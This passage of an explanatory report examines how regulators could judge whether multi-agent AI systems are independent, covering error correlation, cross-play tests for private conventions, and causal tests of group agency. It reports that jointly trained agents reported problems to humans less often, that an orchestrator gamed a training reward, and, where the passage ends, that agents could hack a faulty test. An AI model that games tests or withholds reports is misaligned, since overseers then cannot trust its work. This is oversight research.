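A regulator may want to express all this as a number of agents. Survey statisticians have long had a formula for a similar problem. Interviewing ten people in one neighbourhood provides less information than interviewing ten from across a country, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to a 1965 book by the statistician Leslie Kish.

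Suppose n agents answer the same question and someone averages their answers. Each agent's error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the average contains n terms for the agents' own errors and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the errors were independent, the average of m agents would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be as reliable as the actual group:

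effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for votes between two options. Four agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 count as 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4 independent agents. At ρ = 0.1, they count as 4 / 1.3, or about 3.1. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ however many agents a company adds, so at ρ = 0.6 it stays below 1.7.

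The formula applies only when the agents do the same job. The agents in the financial-report system do different jobs, so a regulator would have to give all four models the same questions and instructions. The result would show how well the models could check each other, but not how well they divide up the work.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people was taken as the correct answer. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent models. A calculation that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous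 answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent.

Other papers cover different tasks. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to find software that matters for encryption. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model configurations to check labels on products sold online. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models chose the better of two answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough estimates of quantities.

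| Work | Agents | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

The effective number is between 1.6 and 2.6 in every case, although the number of agents ranges from 5 to 30. The effective number also depends on what counts as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models counted as about two when each answer was either right or wrong. When the aim was to match the spread of opinion among people, the same models counted as 2.3 to 6.5, depending on the task and how the number was calculated. A law that set a minimum effective number would have to specify the questions, the definition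 of an error and the formula.

It would also have to consider how the orchestrator combines the answers. Suppose three of four agents are copies that always make the same errors, and the fourth is unrelated. The mean correlation is 0.5, so the formula gives 1.6 effective agents. That is correct if the orchestrator averages the answers, but if it takes a majority vote, the three copies always outvote the fourth and the group is equivalent to one agent.

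The estimation experiment allows a rough comparison of the copied build with the independent build. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, against 0.591 for answers from different models. On those figures, four copies would count as 1.08 agents and four different models as 1.44. The independent build is better, but still much closer to one agent than to four.

A group of models can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and they often outvoted the others. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat each of its members.

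### What shared errors do not prove

A high correlation doesn't show that models have a common ancestor or owner. In Kohli's experiment, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93. However, *SynthAVE* found a clear difference between models of the same family (0.53) and models of different families (0.34), so the importance of family seems to vary with the task.

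Accuracy may matter more than which company made the models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but it suggests that regulators who want varied errors might do better to require models of different kinds than models from different companies. Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two members of a small panel, usually strong models that duplicated each other, could make the errors more varied and slightly improve accuracy.

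Models can make the same mistakes without sharing an ancestor. *Shared Item-Level Error* lists other causes, including similar training text, features of the questions and errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered "wrongly", and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. As models improve and make fewer real mistakes, flawed questions could account for a growing share of the remaining errors.

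Some questions also mislead everyone. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation was unavoidable, because any sensible forecaster will be wrong about a surprising event. But human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that surprise doesn't fully explain the models' shared errors.

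A company could also reduce the correlation by making its agents less accurate. If four agents each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding independent random noise with a variance of 1 to each agent's answers lowers the correlation to 0.3 and raises the effective number from 1.4 to 2.1. But it also raises the error variance of their average from 0.70 to 0.95. A regulator would therefore have to check accuracy as well as the effective number.

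A fixed limit on the correlation ρ would be hard to justify. It would be fairer to compare a product's agents with unconnected models of similar accuracy, on the same new questions. A correlation of 0.9 would stand out in the estimation experiment, where different models averaged 0.59. In Kohli's experiment, the 0.44 between OpenAI's two models would hardly stand out against an average of 0.39 for models from different developers. A low correlation needs equally careful interpretation, because agents trained together may learn to make different mistakes that cancel out.

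## Detecting components that were trained together

The jointly trained build would probably pass the ancestry tests, because its four models started from separate random weights. It might also do well in a comparison of errors. To detect the joint training, a regulator could test how well each model works with unfamiliar partners and examine the developer's training records.

### How a shared reward fits models together

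In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The procedure can train several models at once. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), several language models with their own weights take turns on a task, and the whole attempt receives one score. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), every part receives the same final score, but the procedure updates each part's weights using only the text that part produced.

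The earlier filing gives revenue in thousands of dollars, and C copies "5,000" from it without converting. In the few attempts where A multiplies the figure by a thousand, the report scores well, so the procedure makes A more likely to multiply and C more likely to leave the figure as it is. After enough attempts, the two models have a private convention, a rule that works only because both follow it. The opposite rule, in which C converts and A doesn't, would have worked equally well, and which one they learn may depend on chance early in training.

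A single score for everyone is a crude signal, because a good report rewards B even if B's search was useless. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, add a second term for each agent's own work:

reward for one agent = α × team reward + the agent's own reward

In their coding team, one model writes programs and another writes tests. The team reward is the share of a fixed set of tests that the program passes, while the tester's own reward depends on whether a correct reference program passes the tests that the tester wrote. They set α to 1, so the tester gets more reward when the programmer does well. A company that used this formula could truthfully tell a regulator that every agent had its own reward.

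Zhao and colleagues also trained two models to plan routes on a grid. Both started as Qwen3 1.7B, a small open-weight model, and each then learned separately, from its own role.

| Arrangement | Routes solved |
|---|---|
| One agent, no further training | 5% |
| Two agents trained apart, then combined | 16% |
| Two agents trained together | 96% |
| Two agents trained together, then given each other's roles | 6% |

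The difference between 16% and 96% is weaker evidence of mutual adaptation than it looks, because the agents trained apart also scored only 11% and 14.5% on their own. The drop to 6% shows that the two models had specialised, but not that they had a private convention, because each was doing the other's job rather than its own job with a new partner. In the main experiment, a single set of weights that learned both roles did almost as well as two sets (96% against 97%), so most of the benefit seems to come from practising as a team.

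One component can also be trained to fit others that do not adapt in return. In *Compositional RL* (2026), one model learns inside a group, and the updates use only its own text. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a search agent, s3, that is rewarded for how much it improves the answers of a main model whose weights are frozen.

### Central training and separate operation

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) divides methods for training groups of agents into three types: those that centralise both training and operation, those that centralise neither, and the most common type, centralised training with decentralised execution. This last type uses information from the whole group during training, but each agent then runs on only the information available to it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*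 (2024) calls the idea "quite vague" and interprets it broadly. The group information used in training can include the other agents' parameters, their behaviour, or a joint estimate of how well the group is doing.

That estimate often comes from a critic, an extra network that helps with training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the difference between the two stages roughly as follows:

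critic during training: Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N)

agent in operation: aᵢ ~ πᵢ(· | oᵢ)

The critic estimates the value of all N agents' actions in the complete situation s. Each agent i chooses its actions using a policy πᵢ, which depends only on what that agent observes, oᵢ. After training, the developer removes or ignores the critic.

During training, a critic in the financial-report system could receive the filings, C's figures, D's code and A's draft all at once. After training, C would receive only filings and D only figures. An inspector examining the running product would find four different sets of weights, four contexts and some ordinary messages. Each model could run on a different company's computers. The product would no longer contain the critic or the shared reward, which made the models fit together. The company could accurately describe its agents as decentralised in operation.

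### What current language-model teams train

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a partial example. Its "agent swarm" has an orchestrator that creates subagents and gives them tasks to do in parallel. Kimi's announcement gives limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of the model saved partway through training. The procedure treats their answers as outside information and does not train on their work.

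Moonshot froze the subagents because of the credit assignment problem and because training everything together was unstable. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × reward for creating subagents + λ₂ × reward for finished subtasks + reward for the final result

Without the first part, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. With only the first and last, it could create many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The second part discourages this by rewarding completed subtasks. During training λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero, so by the end only the result is rewarded. On a measure of accuracy in broad searches, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and it was up to 4.5 times as fast.

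Kimi's swarm therefore isn't a jointly trained build. The orchestrator may have adapted to its subagents, but they could not have adapted to it. The developer also started with small subagents and later moved to larger ones, which probably made the orchestrator less dependent on any one kind of subagent.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and trained every agent on one collective reward. An agent called the CEO hires up to eight specialists, which share files and a message board. All the agents run on the same weights, so this is the copied build with joint training added. The average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training, which did not estimate each agent's contribution.

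The finished model, Avalon-M1-Mini, scored higher as an organisation than as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. When Zarov and colleagues put Nemotron 3 Super into the same organisation, its scores fell on 12 of the 16. The two models share a base model but differ in their later training, so Avalon seems to have learned to work in this particular kind of organisation. Joint training also made Avalon's agents less likely to report problems to humans in two of three test scenarios, although they almost always refused harmful actions. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because nothing in training rewarded such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

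Outsiders usually can't tell which of these arrangements a commercial product uses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one industrial system, Kimi K2.5, whose developer had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Public documents for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code showed that they can run several agents, but not how the companies had trained the agents to work together.

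### Swapping partners

Researchers who study cooperative games have a test for private conventions. They train several teams separately, exchange members between the teams, and measure how far the scores fall from self-play (a team's score with its original members) to cross-play (its score after the exchange).

Much of this work uses Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. A team scores up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in order. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention in which hinting "blue" tells a partner to play the first card from the left, whatever its colour, while a newcomer would take the hint literally.

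Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). They then paired every agent with every other agent trained with the same method. The basic method was SAD, a leading one at the time. One variant added the task of predicting whether a card was playable. Another added Other-Play, which randomly renames the colours for each agent during training so that agents can't give "blue" a private meaning.

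| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with other partners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| SAD and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| SAD, extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

The SAD agents played almost perfectly with the partners they had trained with, but scored about a tenth as much with equally skilled agents they had not trained with. In one of these new pairs, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood "play your second card". The four methods were nearly indistinguishable in self-play, so a regulator who tested only the complete product would not see how they differ with unfamiliar partners.

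Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the calculation. For two teams that each have an orchestrator A and a reader C, with J as the score of a pair, it is:

self-play = ½ × [J(A₁, C₁) + J(A₂, C₂)]

cross-play = ½ × [J(A₁, C₂) + J(A₂, C₁)]

gap = self-play − cross-play

Here is an invented example, in which a grader marks reports out of 100 and agents B and D stay the same throughout:

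| | Reader C₁ | Reader C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Orchestrator A₁** | 90 | 52 |
| **Orchestrator A₂** | 48 | 88 |

Self-play is (90 + 88) / 2 = 89, cross-play is (52 + 48) / 2 = 50, and the gap is 39 points. If both readers extract figures equally well when tested alone, the gap probably arises because each pair has its own way of passing figures.

The calculation needs a second team, which a regulator may not have. The company could rerun its training with a new random seed, though that would be expensive for large models. Wolski and colleagues tested whether such reruns are a fair substitute for teams from different developers. They varied the details of the code behind Other-Play in a game called Yokai, discarded the 11 of 22 versions that played poorly even with their own partners, and paired the rest. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners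 from different versions. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one game and a method designed to avoid private conventions. For ordinary training, reruns may understate the gap. One agent in Hu and colleagues' paper scored 23.99 in self-play and still scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in their seed.

### Other causes of a gap

Replacing a component with a weaker one can lower the score even if the original components shared no private convention. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) had language models play Hanabi in mixed teams. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams tended to score between the two. Someone whose only test was to replace a Grok player with o4-mini would see the score drop and might wrongly conclude that the Grok players had adapted to each other.

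Exchanging partners in both directions helps with this problem. Suppose replacing C₁ with C₂ lowers any team's score by 20 points. If both orchestrators score 90 with C₁, they both score 70 with C₂, so self-play and cross-play both average 80 and the gap is zero. This works only if the effects of skill add up. If a report is correct only when both A and C are correct, and team 1's models are each right 90% of the time and team 2's 50%, self-play averages (81% + 25%) / 2 = 53% and cross-play averages 45%. The gap is then 8 points even though the models have never adapted to each other. A regulator should therefore match the models for skill before swapping partners in both directions.

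A bad interface can produce a much larger gap. C₂ might label a figure "turnover" where A₁ expects "revenue", and the report would then contain no revenue. A few lines of conversion code should remove this gap. But the same kind of code could also multiply C₁'s figures by a thousand for a new partner, so a private convention is in a sense an undocumented interface. A fair test would let the company publish its message format beforehand and would count only the gap that remains.

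Some gaps arise because one agent learns to leave the work to its partner. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in a cooking game with a small penalty for moving. Under the standard training method, one agent learned to stand still while the other did the work. When two idle agents from different teams were paired, they got very little done. Each idle agent had adapted to its original partner, but without any code or signal between them. The scores of individual pairs show this better than the average does, because two working agents from different teams can do well while two idle ones fail.

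Language models can also show a gap when nobody has trained them together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a lamp, which loses no points, or remove the wall between them, which loses 5. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If the players have not agreed on what the lamp means, Alice does best to remove the wall, which guarantees a net score of 5 points.

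Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the lamp to mean "cat", so two copies of it coordinated well. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning, and the pair failed. The copied build could therefore show a large gap just because its agents share weights, so an ancestry test should come first. Hayler and colleagues also had models write one program containing both players' strategies. Pairing halves of different programs lowered the scores, even when the same model had written both programs. Joint design produced that gap without any joint training.

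### When jointly trained parts pass

A small gap is even weaker evidence, because several training methods, including Other-Play, reduce it while keeping the shared reward. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes another such method, which left a much smaller gap than Other-Play in three-player Hanabi, where Other-Play's two scores were 23.98 and 17.36.

Changing a single training setting can be enough to make separately trained agents compatible. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that, under idealised conditions, a large enough bonus for keeping an agent's choices varied during training makes every run arrive at the same strategy. When they increased this bonus in an otherwise fairly ordinary method, agents from separate runs played Hanabi together almost perfectly. In Yokai, however, a bonus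 large enough to make all runs agree produced extremely poor play.

Qu and colleagues obtained a similar improvement with language models. Two agents solved school mathematics problems by debate, and a problem counted as solved only if both ended with the right answer. During training, each agent faced an adversary that imitated its partner but deviated in harmful ways. When agents of different sizes were then paired for the first time, this method beat standard joint training in all six combinations. The largest improvement was from 71.1% to 84.8%. These figures compare two training methods, so they don't show how performance differs between familiar and unfamiliar partners. No published study seems to have done a full partner swap between teams of jointly trained language models yet.

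Instructions can help too. When Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any signal whose meaning was arbitrary, the agents consistently removed the wall. The instruction reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2, but it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

Training agents with varied partners may actually make them easier to replace, so a company that does this should pass if the law requires only replaceable parts. But if the law requires separate goals or separate training, a small performance gap after swapping agents doesn't show compliance, because the agents may still have learned from the same reward.

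### What training records would add

Training records can provide information that the partner swap can't. A useful set would list every model whose weights changed, the models whose outputs affected each reward, and the partners present at each stage. It would also include the full reward formula, saved versions of the weights, and samples of the messages between agents.

The reward formula matters more than what a company calls it. In Zhao and colleagues' system, any α above zero makes an agent's reward depend on the team's result, even though the agent also has its own reward. A rule against training any model on a reward that depends on another model's output would cover that system. It would also cover Kimi's orchestrator and the s3 searcher, in which only one side learned. A legislator who objects only to mutual adaptation would need a narrower rule that applies only when both sides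 changed.

The records also have to cover the whole training run. Because λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero, records from the last part of Kimi's training would show a reward only for results, and a regulator who saw only those records would not learn that the developer had earlier rewarded the orchestrator for creating subagents. If a developer claims that the subagents stayed frozen, the regulator can simply compare their saved weights from before and after the orchestrator's training, which should be identical.

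Old messages can help explain a gap. If C wrote "5,000,000" early in joint training and drifted towards "5,000" as A learned to multiply, the messages would show the convention forming. If C used thousands from the start, it more likely learned to do so in its earlier training, and A adapted to it.

The company supplies these records and could leave out a training run, so a partner swap is a useful check on them. If the records describe four separately trained models, but the models work well only with each other even with a published message format, the company should have to explain why.

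## Measuring whether a group of agents behaves as one

A regulator could study how a company's agents behave together, regardless of how the company made them. Researchers have proposed two formal tests of whether a group acts as one agent. The first is statistical and needs only a record of what the agents did. In the second, which is experimental, someone changes part of the system and checks whether a simpler model that treats the group as one actor with one goal predicts what happens.

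### Redundancy and synergy

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built the statistical test on information decomposition, a method for sorting out what several sources reveal about an outcome. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish three types of information:

- Unique information is available from only one source.
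- Redundant information is available from each of several sources.
- Synergistic information is available only from several sources together.

If agents B and C have both read that a company's revenue fell, either can report it, so the information is redundant. The earlier puzzle in which three agents each hold a 0 or 1 is an example of synergy, because no one can tell whether the number of ones is odd without knowing all three digits.

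For two agents whose behaviour is X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y, the types add up as follows:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

As before, I measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits. One bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An observer can measure what each agent reveals alone and what both reveal together, but these three measurements can't determine four unknowns, so somebody has to define one of them. A common choice is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. Riedl and Rosas describe several alternatives and conclude that none is best for every purpose, so a law that used the method would have to specify a definition.

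The number of terms also grows so quickly that the full calculation is impractical for six or more agents. One of Riedl's tests avoids this by comparing the whole group with its members:

score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − sum over all agents of I(Xₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is a measurement of the whole group, and t is the round. The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its next state. The second adds up how well each agent's present behaviour predicts that next state. A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its next state better than the agents' behaviour does when each agent is taken separately.

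Suppose two agents each choose "high" or "low" in every round. Each agent's choices look like coin tosses, but the two choices alternate between matching and differing from one round to the next. Let V be whether they match. The current value of V predicts the next value perfectly, which provides one bit of information, and neither agent's choice alone predicts anything. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

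Now suppose the two agents are copies in lockstep, both alternating between "high" and "low". V is now whether the group's total is high or low. V's current value still predicts its next value perfectly, but so does each agent's current choice, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With ten such copies it would be −9. Riedl and Rosas state that, in general, cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. Copies in lockstep are about the clearest case of many agents acting as one, yet this test gives them its lowest scores.

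### A guessing game with three prompts

Riedl tried the method on groups of ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden number. The agents can't exchange messages and aren't told how many others are playing. Their only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is hard for agents that all use the same strategy. Say the hidden number is 105 and all ten agents keep halving the remaining range. They guess 25 each (a total of 250), then 12 (120), 6 (60), 9 (90), 10 (100) and 11 (110). The total jumps from 100 to 110 and never reaches 105. To win, some agents have to guess 10 while others guess 11, with no way to agree on who guesses which.

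Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt kept the characters and also told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

A positive score could arise by chance, or because all ten agents react to the same feedback, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the group's total but destroys any lasting roles. The other rearranges short blocks of rounds, which disrupts how the agents' guesses follow one another over time.

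The table gives three of the results, with low p-values where chance is an unlikely explanation.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-parts score above zero (p-value) | 1.5 × 10^-16 | 6.6 × 10^-7 | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents together predict the group's next error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10^-14 |

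All three prompts produced some synergy. Only the theory-of-mind groups settled into a pattern in which a few agents' guesses predicted the whole group's next error. Agents in those groups also differed most consistently from each other, with some tending to guess high and others low. The share of groups that won did not differ significantly across the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy by itself predicted winning, although groups with both did better.

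This is a serious problem for a legal test. In every condition the agents ran on the same weights, had no tools and couldn't communicate. Changing only the wording of the prompts was enough to change the group's statistical signature, and a company could do the same just before an inspection.

The result also depends on the analyst's choices. Riedl repeated the test for pairs of agents after sorting the guesses into three categories instead of two. With straight-line trends removed from the guesses, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.991). With simple programs that halve the range as the baseline instead, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second comparison stricter, which seems right, but a company could defend using either.

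Single runs were also uninformative. The whole-minus-parts score was significant at the 5% level in only about 3.5% of groups, no more than expected by chance. The strong p-values in the table come from combining hundreds of groups, presumably because many of their scores deviated slightly in the same direction. A regulator could run a product hundreds of times, at least if the task is as short as this one. However, Riedl used only one task, chosen because it requires complementary behaviour. Three other models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

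### One goal in place of many agents

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses prediction to test whether a group of agents behaves as one. It compares a detailed model of the system, which includes each agent, its goal and the causes that connect them, with a simpler model in which one goal-directed actor replaces several agents. A translation connects the two models. The group counts as one agent if the simpler model correctly predicts the group's behaviour, both as things stand and after every intervention that the translation covers. An intervention is a deliberate change to part of the system, such as an agent's goal or the effects of its actions.

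The main example is an actor paired with a critic. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each possible action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither has the reward itself as its goal.

Here is an invented version. The actor can write a short report or a long one. Customers finish 70% of short reports and 20% of long ones. A customer who finishes a report renews the subscription 90% of the time, and one who doesn't renews 10% of the time. An accurate critic predicts:

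short report: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

long report: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The actor therefore writes short reports. If customers start to finish 95% of long reports, the critic's prediction for a long report rises to 0.86, and the actor switches to long ones. A simpler model with no critic, in which one agent chooses whatever brings the most renewals, predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in an example with two actions and two outcomes, the simpler model predicts the actor's choice for every set of probabilities, as long as the critic's predictions are accurate.

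A standard test for incentives, applied separately to the actor and the critic, suggests that neither has a reason to influence whether customers finish reports, although the pair together does. A regulator who checked the components one at a time could therefore approve both and miss what they do together.

The definition needs a safeguard, because any object can count as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something that behaves differently in at least some circumstances. They can then prove when a group is not one. The higher-level decision does not belong to a non-trivial agent under three conditions:

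- The parts behind the decision follow fixed rules that stay the same whatever else changes.
- The simpler model keeps apart all the situations on which the decision depends.
- Somebody could bring about every setting of the simpler model by intervening in the real system.

Four conventional scripts might meet these conditions. If D is a script that calculates last year's growth, it will keep doing so after customers start wanting forecasts, and connecting it to three equally rigid scripts doesn't make the group adapt. Showing that language models meet the conditions is harder. Their weights stay fixed in use, but an agent that receives a message saying that customers want forecasts will probably write forecasts. Whether the agent follows a fixed rule appears to depend on whether the regulator treats the message as an ordinary input or as a change to the system.

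### Countries as single agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also show how to measure the fit when it isn't perfect. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Every citizen has a payoff of the form

payoff = a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d vary from person to person. An intervention, which could represent a tax or a campaign, lowers a for some citizens. Each country then responds to its own voters and to the other countries.

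The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a payoff of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 new interventions. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that assumes interventions have no effect.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents | Change in error |
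|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country then chooses the level with the highest total payoff. The sum of the citizens' payoffs has exactly the same form as the country's formula, so the one-agent model has to fit, and the remaining error comes from estimating the translation. The 95.0% is therefore weaker evidence than the result for the median rule, where a good fit was not guaranteed.

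Under the last rule, each country picks a citizen at random and follows that person's preferences. Each chosen citizen acts rationally, but the country's goal changes with each draw, and no model could predict the draws. The poor result therefore reflects chance as well as the lack of a stable goal.

### What a regulator would have to change

To apply this to the financial-report system, a regulator would first have to write down a goal for the group, such as accurate reports at low cost, and what that goal predicts. Without that step, somebody could choose a goal afterwards to fit almost any behaviour. The regulator would then have to intervene on the things that shape the agents' choices:

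- the reward or payment for a report, for example by making errors more expensive
- one agent's instructions, while the others' stay the same
- the messages between agents, by delaying, removing or altering some of them
- the tools and data available, for example by raising the price of B's searches.

Suppose errors start to have worse consequences. If C double-checks its figures, B looks for a second source and A allows more time for both, one goal explains all three changes. If only C changes, because only its instructions mention errors, the one-agent model's prediction is wrong.

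To run this test, the regulator needs permission to edit prompts, messages and payments, because watching the product through its customer interface is not enough. One company can grant that permission for the copied build, but four would have to grant it for the independent build. Intervening on a reward that an agent received only in training is even harder, because the change has no effect until somebody retrains the agent. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only as a future application, and nobody seems to have run the test on a commercial product yet.

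A shared goal does not guarantee a positive result either. Suppose A and C each get 2 points if both use a new file format, 1 point if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent in charge of both would always choose the new format. The pair would count as one agent if each chose assuming the other would follow, so the result depends on how the agents reason about each other. The jointly trained build could get stuck in the same way, and it would then not count as one agent even though a single reward shaped all its parts.

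### Group agency

Philosophers asked when a group is an agent long before the question applied to AI. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed Christian List, who helped develop the idea of group agency. List says an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of them. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square can't, even if it forms patterns that nobody in it planned.

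List also separates agency from the benefits of pooling answers. He cites a 1990s study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller compared students' scores on a multiple-choice exam with the score of an imaginary student who gave the class's most common answer to each question. The imaginary student scored much higher than the real students' average. Yet the class had no goal as a group, and the students had not worked together. A set of agents can therefore outperform its members without being an agent itself.

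Riedl's score detects when agents' behaviour fits together, which could also be true of the crowd. It doesn't test any of List's three conditions. The causal test comes closer, because it checks whether a goal explains how the group responds to change. It tests only indirectly whether the group represents its environment, since a group with no information about a change could hardly adapt to it.

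Like Tomašev and colleagues, List looks to corporate liability as a model for handling harm that nobody can trace to a particular person, a problem he calls a "responsibility gap". He is cautious about applying this approach to AI because a court can take a company's assets, but it isn't obvious what it could take from a group of AI agents.

A company is also a group agent, though its members are separate people who have their own minds and can resign. Under List's conditions, the independent build could qualify as a group agent just as easily as the copied build. Showing that a group is an agent therefore doesn't show whether its members are independent, which is the main concern of a law about distributed systems.

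### Coupling after deployment

Agents that behave independently in a test can stop doing so once they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents received programming problems with one faulty test that a correct program always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by making its program output whatever the faulty test expected.

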